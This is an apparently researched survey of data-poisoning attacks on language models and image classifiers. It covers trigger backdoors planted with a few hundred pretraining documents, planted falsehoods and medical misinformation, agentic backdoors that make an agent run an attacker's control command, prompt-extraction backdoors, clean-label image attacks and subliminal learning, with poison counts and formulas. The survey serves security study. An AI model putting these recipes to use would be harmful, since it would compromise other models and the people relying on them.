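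Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant using much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. An attacker can try to plant text in the data for either stage.

A poisoned pretraining document can tie a trigger phrase to a behaviour by following the phrase with an example of what the model should produce after it. Or it can assert a falsehood, for instance that a certain kind of battery is safe in the hold of an aircraft. A falsehood needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat it to anyone who asks. In post-training data, a poison is usually a request paired with the response the attacker wants. Attackers can optimize text with gradients, but every poison in this section is heuristic. Some attackers had a language model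 write their documents, which still counts as heuristic because they didn't optimize the wording through the model.

Many assistants search the web or a company's files and paste what they find into the prompt. A false page can mislead such an assistant, but unlike poisoned training data, it changes no parameters, and its influence ends once the page is no longer in the prompt. Manipulated prompts don't change parameters either, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* treats them separately from poisoned fine-tuning. An attacker can also combine poisoned training data with pages that an assistant looks up. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, imagine a publisher that plants a trigger in training data and then puts the same trigger on its own web pages, so that any assistant that looks up those pages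 produces nonsense.

### From a share of the corpus to a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could compromise a finished chatbot. Their attacker can insert documents up to a fixed share of the corpus, usually 0.1%, but doesn't know the model's architecture or tokenizer and can't influence the data order or post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In one attack, the poisons taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Even after post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while their output without it was as coherent as a clean model's. The attack still clearly worked when the poisons made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

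Every model in these experiments was trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether poisoning a larger corpus requires more poisons or the same number.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, which brought the number of set-ups to eight. For each set-up, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

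The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poison began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token was roughly as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisons, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

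The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, the share Zhang and colleagues assumed, would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisons | Poisons needed to reach 0.1% |
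|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The contrast between 155,000 and 250 documents is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who chose 0.1% as a budget and never claimed that the gibberish attack required that much. Their attack still clearly succeeded at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, which is a million tokens. At 100,000 tokens, success was no longer clear. In the later experiments, 168,000 tokens (100 documents) were too few, but 420,000 (250 documents) were enough. The two papers therefore agree quite well about how much text it takes to plant this behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that this amount hardly changes as the corpus grows more than twentyfold.

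The experiments don't show where the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, and they used far less training data than the trillions of tokens on which commercial developers pretrain models.

### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

Because gibberish is easy to teach, Souly and colleagues also tried a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they started with a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisons mixed in. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had been trained on, not on their share. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger didn't set off the backdoor.

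The model needed more poisons to learn the behaviour when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of consecutive steps, and crowding the poisons together means that fewer steps include them. A real attacker's poisons would be scattered thinly through the corpus, so this should seldom matter.

For the third, more dangerous behaviour, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisons still determined success, provided the poisoned and clean examples were mixed randomly. The fine-tuned model kept refusing harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poisons.

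Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Geiping and colleagues had much less success against Google's image service, which also hides its architecture, but the two results are not directly comparable because the fine-tuning attacker writes the desired response into each example, much as the clerk chose his own labels. Fine-tuning data is also harder to reach than the web. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might poison it through the outside contractors who write it, but say that researchers have studied this route less.

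### What this attacker knew

Souly and colleagues define their attacker by how many examples the attacker can alter, and their threat model doesn't spell out what the attacker knows. The poisons themselves show what the pretraining attack needs. Of the seven things worth knowing about a victim, it uses very few:

- It uses no architecture, parameters or training details. The same recipe worked on four sizes of model, and nobody computed anything from a surrogate.
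- It needs no list of the clean training data. The poisons borrow their openings from a public collection of text, but presumably any ordinary prose would do.
- The exact input doesn't matter, because any prompt with the trigger in it should set off the behaviour.
- Like the sticker, the trigger has to be rare in clean data, which an odd enough string should ensure.
- It depends heavily on how the victim collects data. In the experiments all 250 documents reached the training set intact, because the researchers put them there.

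An attacker who uses the model directly can set off the backdoor by typing the trigger. To affect other users, the attacker must put the trigger in something that those users or their assistants will read.

This poison requires about as little knowledge from the attacker as any in the published experiments. Nearly all the attacker's uncertainty is about data collection, which the experiments hold fixed.

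### When the number matters and when the share does

Why doesn't more clean text dilute the poisons? The ideal classifier from the sticker example suggests an answer. If $n$ poisons and $m$ clean documents of similar length contain the trigger, its counterpart for text would give the attacker's continuation with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If nobody else writes the trigger, $m$ stays zero however large the corpus becomes. A pattern must also appear often enough for a real model to learn it, which would explain why there is a minimum. Souly and colleagues offer a different reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples and this makes up for the dilution. That may well contribute, but it can't fully explain the result, because success was still similar when they held the size of the smaller models fixed and varied the amount of clean text fourfold.

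On this account, the finding should not extend to every goal. An attacker who wants to lower a model's quality in general has no rare trigger to rely on. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that case by training poisoned models alongside clean ones of the same architecture, token budget and schedule. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, for different poisoned shares $\varepsilon$, and found that it roughly follows

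$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. The values of $a$ weren't whole numbers, which is mathematically odd. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around a well-behaved optimum, the damage should generally grow with the square of the share. They attribute the departure to data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. For the attacker, the exact exponent matters less than the fact that the formula contains a share. If $a$ were 1, for example, a fixed set of poisons would do about 22 times less harm in a corpus of 260 billion tokens than in one of 12 billion, with everything else equal.

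False claims should fall in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smaller corpus has 1,000 accurate documents about taking batteries on planes and an attacker adds 250 false ones. The ideal model would repeat the false claim 20% of the time. If the larger corpus covers the topic in proportion, it has about 21,700 accurate documents, and the same 250 false ones would bring the figure to only 1.1%. The attacker would do better with a claim about a topic few people write about. This reasoning assumes an idealized model, and the experiments with false claims described next don't settle whether it holds.

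### Planted falsehoods

In the same experiments as the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues planted 50 preferences between products and 50 wrong answers to factual comparisons. For each comparison they generated 50 questions, using 40 for training and keeping 10 for testing. The poisons were short dialogues in which the assistant always sided with the attacker's choice. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. The attack needs no trigger, so any user who asks can get the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it only at the full poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens of their corpus.

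Alber, Yang and colleagues tested far smaller amounts of poisoned text, using medical misinformation, in a *Nature Medicine* article that a US health agency summarizes in PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, using false articles written by AI, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the work. The three fields they targeted included general medicine and neurosurgery, according to TechSpot. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions of adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

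That increase is modest, and it concerns prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, not the questions that patients typically ask. The more worrying result is that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have noticed nothing. Checking the models' answers against a database of medical relationships worked much better and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. (NYU Langone also writes that the misinformation went into models such as GPT-4. This looks like a mistake, since altering a copy of the Pile doesn't alter a model that OpenAI has already trained.)

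A share of 0.001% is more than Souly and colleagues needed. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, it would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times the length of their 250 documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested planting preferences through short comments like those a person might leave on a web page. For each of three pairs of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 questions with slanted answers, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data in which poisons made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. The pretrained models shifted clearly towards the favoured company, by roughly the same amount at every model size, particularly when poisons made up a larger share of the tokens. At the lowest share, the largest model was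 trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues held the number of poisons fixed while adding clean text. We would expect a stable effect at a stable share if the share matters for opinions and facts, but this result doesn't rule out that the number matters instead. Both groups also measured success by which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. A model can lean towards Airbus by this measure and still give a balanced answer when someone asks about aircraft.

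Plain false prose survives rewriting better than gibberish does. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, which is the closest thing they have to relabelling. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poisons that taught a model to produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived with their meaning intact. A rewriting model is meant to preserve a text's meaning, so it tends to preserve false claims too.

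### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

In post-training, developers typically fine-tune the model on sample conversations and then train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, often with direct preference optimization. Some add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. An attacker who planted text in the pretraining data has usually not tampered with this later data, and training on it could erase the poisons' effects.

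Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their pretraining backdoors against realistic post-training. They did continue training the language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisons into the training data. Three mixtures had each produced a success rate of nearly 100%, but those rates then declined differently. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Three cases are probably too few to support a general rule, and Souly and colleagues don't propose one.

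Zhang and colleagues had already tested all four of their attacks after fine-tuning and preference training. Gibberish, planted beliefs and a backdoor that makes the model repeat its own prompt all survived. That backdoor could expose confidential instructions, and on models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-crafted request did on clean models. A million tokens were enough for the gibberish attack, only about 2.4 times what Souly and colleagues used, so the Souly backdoor could plausibly survive too. The comparison is indirect because Zhang and colleagues' poisons imitated chats with an assistant, while Souly and colleagues' were plain documents.

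The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no more harmful than clean ones, and with the trigger present they often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. They contrast the result with an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose backdoors did survive safety training. Hubinger's team installed them after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which gives an attacker far more influence than a few web pages do.

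By the end of 2025, the only backdoor shown to need a few hundred pretraining documents and survive post-training at a similar dose made the model produce nonsense. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed this limitation in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by testing a more harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poisons were meant to make the agent run a command that gives the attacker control of the machine.

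Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less than almost any other in this literature. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, tokenizer, clean data or training settings, or the finished agent's instructions, tools and chat format. They assume only that the poisoned documents enter the corpus at random positions. Some of the poisons demonstrate the behaviour in sample conversations, while others state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a software changelog note listing which command belongs to which situation. They tried two kinds of trigger, a rare string of characters and file paths containing a particular company's name. Such file paths can turn up in a user's request without any help from the attacker.

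With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned by documents stating the rule, the finished agents did the following after fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File paths with a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Further post-training made little difference once the agent had learned the chat format. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The backdoor also worked on file paths that did not appear in the poisons. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger.

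For these percentages, Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the command at least once, so 92.7% doesn't mean that nine runs in ten go wrong. An agent that produced it on 1% of runs for every prompt would score about 28%. They reasonably argue for this measure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

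Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues, since 0.1% of their corpus is about 500,000 documents. When they tried smaller numbers for the largest model with the rare string, 2,500 documents gave a success rate of 1.4%. These documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish at every model size in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. The same seed had scored 20.0% at the full 0.1%, against an average of 10.5% over three seeds. A trace of the backdoor does seem to survive, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But a few hundred documents have not yet been enough to make a model reliably take a harmful action after full post-training.

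An attacker who plants sample conversations has to choose a chat format for them, while one who states the rule in prose doesn't have to guess the victim's format. Not knowing that format, Hu and colleagues used 32 public ones, all different from the real one. On the largest model, the conversations succeeded 3.2% of the time with file paths and never with the rare string, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% for the prose documents. Their explanation is that demonstrations teach a habit, which later training on ordinary conversations overwrites, whereas a stated rule becomes knowledge that the model can apply in any format. That fits the results, but the prose documents also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so some of the gap may be due to variety.

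The papers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison lastingly. Success rose with size in every configuration Hu and colleagues tested, while Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase only for the prompt-repeating backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted opinions. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while their 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The poisons made up the same share of the corpus at every size, so dilution can't explain the drop.

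The disagreement may arise because a rare trigger never appears in clean post-training data, so that training doesn't correct the model's response to it, while ordinary conversations could well affect how a model compares two companies. If so, larger models would be easier to plant a backdoor in but harder to plant an opinion in. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the largest that Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion.

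## Poisons that break the link between optimization and knowledge

The yellow sticker and the planted documents need no optimization and very little knowledge of the victim's model, while feature collision needs a great deal of both. At least two attacks break this link between optimization and knowledge. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to compute a backdoor trigger that works on networks quite unlike the surrogate it was computed on. In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picks up one of the first model's preferences, such as a preference for cats. Nobody optimizes the numbers, but they work well mainly when both models come from the same base model.

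Whether an attacker optimized a poison therefore doesn't determine whether its effect depends on features specific to one model. The table gives an example of each combination and what the attacker needs to know for it.

| | Depends on one model's features | Depends mostly on features that many models share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Feature collision: the parameters of the victim's feature extractor, and the target photo | Narcissus: the victim's task, photos of the target class, and other photos of the same general kind |
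| Heuristic | Number lists in subliminal learning: the victim's base model, and roughly how the victim fine-tunes and prompts it | The *BadNets* patch with changed labels: the form of the input, the set of labels, and where the trigger will appear |

Many attacks fall between the two columns, including some whose inventors say they need no knowledge of the victim at all.

### An optimized trigger that works on many networks

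The Narcissus attacker contributes photos to a victim who collects them from many people. They want the trained classifier to give one label, say "bird", to any photo that carries their trigger. They know what the classifier is for and have photos of birds, but they have no training photos of the other classes and don't know the network. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on public photos of other things, then fine-tunes it for five passes over the bird photos.
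2. They use the surrogate to compute one faint pattern, $\delta$, that covers the whole image.
3. They add $\delta$ to a few bird photos, keep the correct labels, and submit them.
4. Once the victim has trained, they add $\delta$ at three times its original strength to any photo they want classified as a bird.

The pattern comes from

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,\text{bird}\big)$$

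where $D$ is the set of bird photos, $F_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate, and the condition keeps every pixel change within $\varepsilon$, here 16 out of 255. In other words, $\delta$ is the pattern that makes the surrogate most confident that bird photos show birds. The *BadNets* patch is arbitrary, and training has to attach it to a label. The Narcissus pattern already has something in common with the class it points to.

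With 25 poisons among the 50,000 photos of CIFAR-10, victim models gave the attacker's label to 97% of triggered photos. The rate was 99.9% with three poisons among 12,454 photos of public figures, and 86% with 50 poisons among the 100,000 photos of TinyImageNet. The models were trained with random crops and other standard augmentation.

All of those victims were ResNet-18 networks, the same as the surrogate, so Zeng and colleagues also tried every pairing of three architectures on CIFAR-10. The lowest success rate was 82%, for an EfficientNet surrogate and a ResNet-18 victim. Matching the architectures didn't reliably help. Against an EfficientNet victim, a ResNet-18 surrogate reached nearly 100% and an EfficientNet surrogate only 88%. The best surrogate overall was GoogLeNet, which was also the most accurate of the three classifiers. Zeng and colleagues explain that $\delta$ points towards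 the inside of the target class, and that this direction depends more on the class's appearance than on the location of a particular network's decision boundaries.

The attacker still needs some data, and the bird photos in these experiments came from the victim's own training set, so the results don't show how well an attacker would do with their own bird photos. The public photos mattered less. For CIFAR-10 they came from TinyImageNet, which shares no classes with it, and a surrogate trained only on them still gave 86%. The attacker also has to add a pattern to every pixel of the input, which someone carrying a suitcase past a camera can't do. For such cases Zeng and colleagues designed a small square version, optimized under random rotations, positions and changes of colour, and report that it works on physical objects.

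### A surrogate that need not match

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, turn gradient matching into a backdoor attack. Their attacker wants photos of one class, say dogs, to get the label "cat" whenever they carry a small coloured patch, but never puts the patch in the training set. Gradient matching aligned the poisons' gradient with that of a single mislabelled target photo. Sleeper Agent replaces the target's gradient with an average over many dog photos $x_k$ with the patch $\tau$ on them:

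$$g_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_k+\tau,\theta),\,\text{cat}\big)$$

The attacker then adjusts cat photos, changing each pixel value by at most 16, until their combined gradient points the same way. Training on these correctly labelled cats should have an effect similar to training on patched dogs labelled "cat".

Two refinements make the attack much more successful. The attacker picks the cat photos with the largest gradients, since those influence training most. The attacker also retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while crafting the poisons, because the victim will train on poisoned data too. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with neither refinement, about 60% with either one, and 85% with both. With only 50 poisons, the full attack succeeded 25% of the time.

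Those figures apply when the attacker uses the right architecture. Poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on the two other architectures tested. Souri and colleagues also built ensembles of four surrogates that left out the victim's architecture. Geiping and colleagues had not tested this in their mixed-ensemble experiment. Success averaged 54% with these ensembles, compared with 73% for six surrogates that included the victim's architecture. An attacker can therefore do fairly well against an architecture they never considered, though knowing it adds about 20 points.

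Souri and colleagues describe an attacker without access to the victim's parameters, architecture or learning procedure. The attacker does need the clean training data, to train the surrogate and to supply the dog photos and the future poisons. Sleeper Agent therefore requires less knowledge of the model than feature collision but more knowledge of the data than Narcissus.

### An attack that claims to need no knowledge

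In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu call their 2020 attack, BlackCard, "knowledge-oblivious", meaning that the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker also can't mislabel poisons or alter the target photo.

The attacker takes a public network trained for the same task and trains a copy of it to give the target photo $t$ the label of some base photo $b$. They then turn the base photo into a poison $x$ by minimizing

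$$\|x-b\|^2+\alpha\Big(\|q(x)-1\|^2-\|f(x)-f(b)\|^2+\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2\Big)$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered copy gives to the base label, $f$ gives the features in the original network, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between appearance and effect. The first and last terms are those of feature collision: the poison should look like the base photo but have the features of the target. The term with $q$ makes the altered copy sure of the base label. The term with a minus sign pushes the poison's features away from those of the base photo, so that the victim has to learn the label from the target's features.

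Guo and Liu argue that a victim network with similar or better features will detect the target's features in the poison and associate them with the base label. This intuition is unproven and assumes that features found in one network carry over to another. An attack that relies on this assumption needs the two networks to be somewhat similar, even if the attacker never learns which network the victim uses.

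On five of six image tasks, a single poison succeeded in at least 98% of trials. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, it succeeded in only 10.4%. Using several poisons succeeded in every trial on all six tasks. The single poison may have had no effect on CIFAR-10, because a label chosen at random from ten classes would match the attacker's intended label 10% of the time.

The main target was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes. That probably made the attack easier, because the clean training data contains no labeled black cards to counteract the poison. If the target were a photo of a dog, thousands of clean dog photos would counteract it. Guo and Liu show examples with other targets, such as a speed-limit sign, but the success rates they report are for the card.

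The attacker also needs to know more than the name suggests:

- the task and the names of the labels, as Guo and Liu acknowledge;
- the target photo;
- a suitable public network. Those listed for object recognition include one already trained on CIFAR-10, the victim's own dataset, so the attacker did without the photos but not without what a network had learned from them;
- roughly how accurate the victim is. When a CIFAR-10 victim had 74% accuracy and the surrogate had 92%, the victim gave the attacker's label a probability of 0.15%. When the victim was the more accurate of the two, the probability was nearly always close to 100%.

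Guo and Liu answer the last point by noting that victims tend to choose the best model available, so an attacker can pick a worse one. That is reasonable, but it is the opposite of the advice for Narcissus, where the most accurate surrogate worked best. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues doesn't include BlackCard, whose formula penalizes pixel changes without setting a firm limit on them. BlackCard's success rates are far above those of feature collision in that benchmark, so they deserve a test under the same conditions.

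### Correct labels without optimization

Narcissus, Sleeper Agent and BlackCard are all clean-label, which could suggest that correct labels require optimization. They don't. An attacker can put yellow stickers on harmless bags, submit the photos with the correct label "safe", and hope that the classifier learns the sticker. Such a poison is both heuristic and clean-label. (The opposite combination also exists, as in *The Eminence in Shadow*, where mislabelled photos carry an optimized trigger.)

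The plain clean-label backdoor is weak for a reason that the earlier logistic regression makes visible. If the model already gives the poison's label a probability $q$, one training step changes the weights on the sticker's features $s$ by

$$\alpha\,(1-q)\,s$$

With invented values, a suspicious bag labelled "safe" might have a $q$ of 0.02, so the factor $1-q$ is 0.98. A harmless bag with the same label might have a $q$ of 0.98, giving a factor of 0.02. The mislabelled poison would then strengthen the model's link between the sticker and "safe" 49 times as much as the correctly labelled one. When the label is correct, the model can already predict it from the bag alone, so it learns almost nothing from the sticker.

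In the clean-label backdoor attack that Turner and colleagues (2018) devised and Schwarzschild and colleagues later benchmarked, the attacker first makes the photos harder to recognize, then stamps on an ordinary trigger. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attacker can make the photos harder to recognize by blending in features of another class with an image-generating network, or by adding an adversarial perturbation, a faint change of pixels computed to make a classifier misjudge the photo. If the perturbation lowers $q$ from 0.98 to 0.3, the factor $1-q$ rises from 0.02 to 0.7, and the trigger matters again. The trigger is still arbitrary, and the label is still correct. Only the perturbation is optimized, and only it requires a surrogate and, according to Zeng and colleagues, photos from all the classes.

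Zeng and colleagues compared these attacks at very small poison budgets:

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | TinyImageNet, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | changed | 88% | 0.4% |
| *BadNets* patch | correct | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Turner and colleagues | correct | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | correct | 6% | 4% |
| Narcissus | correct | 97% | 86% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the labels raised the patch's success from 2.6% to 88% without any optimization, so most of the difficulty comes from keeping the labels correct. Optimizing the photos, as Turner and colleagues do, helped very little here. However, the comparison puts their method at a disadvantage, because their trigger had to stay within a pixel bound of 16 in the poisons while the plain patch had no such limit. Souri and colleagues also dimmed the trigger to meet that bound and found an average success rate of 3.7%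 with 500 poisons. The attack did far better in its original set-up, with a visible patch and no augmentation.

An attacker without a surrogate can compensate by using more poisons. The plain patch with correct labels exceeded 90% once it appeared on 70% of the bird photos, or 3,500 poisons. This agrees with the calculation above, in which 3,500 poisons at 0.02 each add up to more than 25 poisons at 0.98 each. But the classifier's accuracy on ordinary birds fell from 94% to about 85%, which could alert the victim, and few attackers supply most of a class's images.

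### Number lists that depend on the base model

Subliminal learning is the clearest case of a poison that requires a lot of knowledge even though nobody optimized it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats. The student often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

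The teacher only samples its answers, so the lists count as heuristic poisons here even though a model wrote them. A victim who read every line would find only numbers, with no mention of cats. Nief and colleagues name data poisoning as a possible use.

Why would numbers carry a preference? Cloud and colleagues' explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize it, relies on a shared starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the base model, and suppose the teacher differs from it by a small change $\Delta_T$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ towards the teacher's outputs, measured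 by half the squared error, moves by

$$\Delta_S=\alpha\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\langle\Delta_S,\Delta_T\rangle=\alpha\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts were about, and moves partly along it whenever the change affects the outputs at all. If that change also produces a love of cats, the student acquires some of it from numbers. The argument requires the student to have the same $\theta_0$ and the same $J$. In a different model, the parameters don't correspond to the teacher's, and imitating its numbers needn't move the student towards cats. (In the experiments the teacher's parameters don't change, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the instruction acts much like a vector added to the model's internal activations.)

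*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats a toy experiment from Cloud and colleagues that shows the same mechanism in a small image network. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and has three spare outputs that nobody trains. The student starts from the same random values as the teacher and is trained only to reproduce the teacher's spare outputs on images of noise, yet it also learns to classify digits.

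### When the student has a different base model

Several experiments with mismatched models failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and OLMo, two openly available model families, in both directions with three animals, and none of the six combinations showed a clear gain. For example, the rate at which a Qwen student named the cat fell from 2.0% to 1.2% after training on OLMo's numbers, while an OLMo student's rate went from 1.5% to 1.7% after training on Qwen's.

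*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same with a skill. A student got better at counting letters in text by training on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher that had learned the skill and shared its base model. But a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from a teacher without the skill. The Nemotron model could learn the task, since it scored 80.9% after direct training.

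Tang and colleagues have shown that teacher and student don't always need to share their starting weights for subliminal learning to occur. They trained teachers and students from small models whose histories they could control, and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* had argued in August 2026 that shared starting weights were necessary, because the structures that link a preference to a pattern of numbers don't arise independently in two networks.

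| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

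The gain is how much more probability the student gives to the teacher's animal than its matched control does. Far more students beat every control than expected by chance, even across families, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. But the typical gain was tiny when the models differed, and the medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls. One student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points, so large effects are possible. In the Pythia models, however, the strongest results across models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

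Larger models show the same gap. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same difference.

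The small effect that does transfer to other models may come from associations that many models share. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. For students from the same model as the teacher, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A frequency is a much simpler signal than a particular sequence, so another model might plausibly link it to the same animal, though Tang and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

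### How the victim fine-tunes it

Besides the base model, the attacker would have to get the fine-tuning method and the system prompt right. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%.

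Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest rank worked best, and full fine-tuning also passed on a preference given enough data, in one case a million lists. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect with full fine-tuning, in a small model. The researchers therefore disagree about whether LoRA is necessary, but agree that the training details matter. With 25,800 lists, the student named the cat 87% of the time at the smallest rank and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

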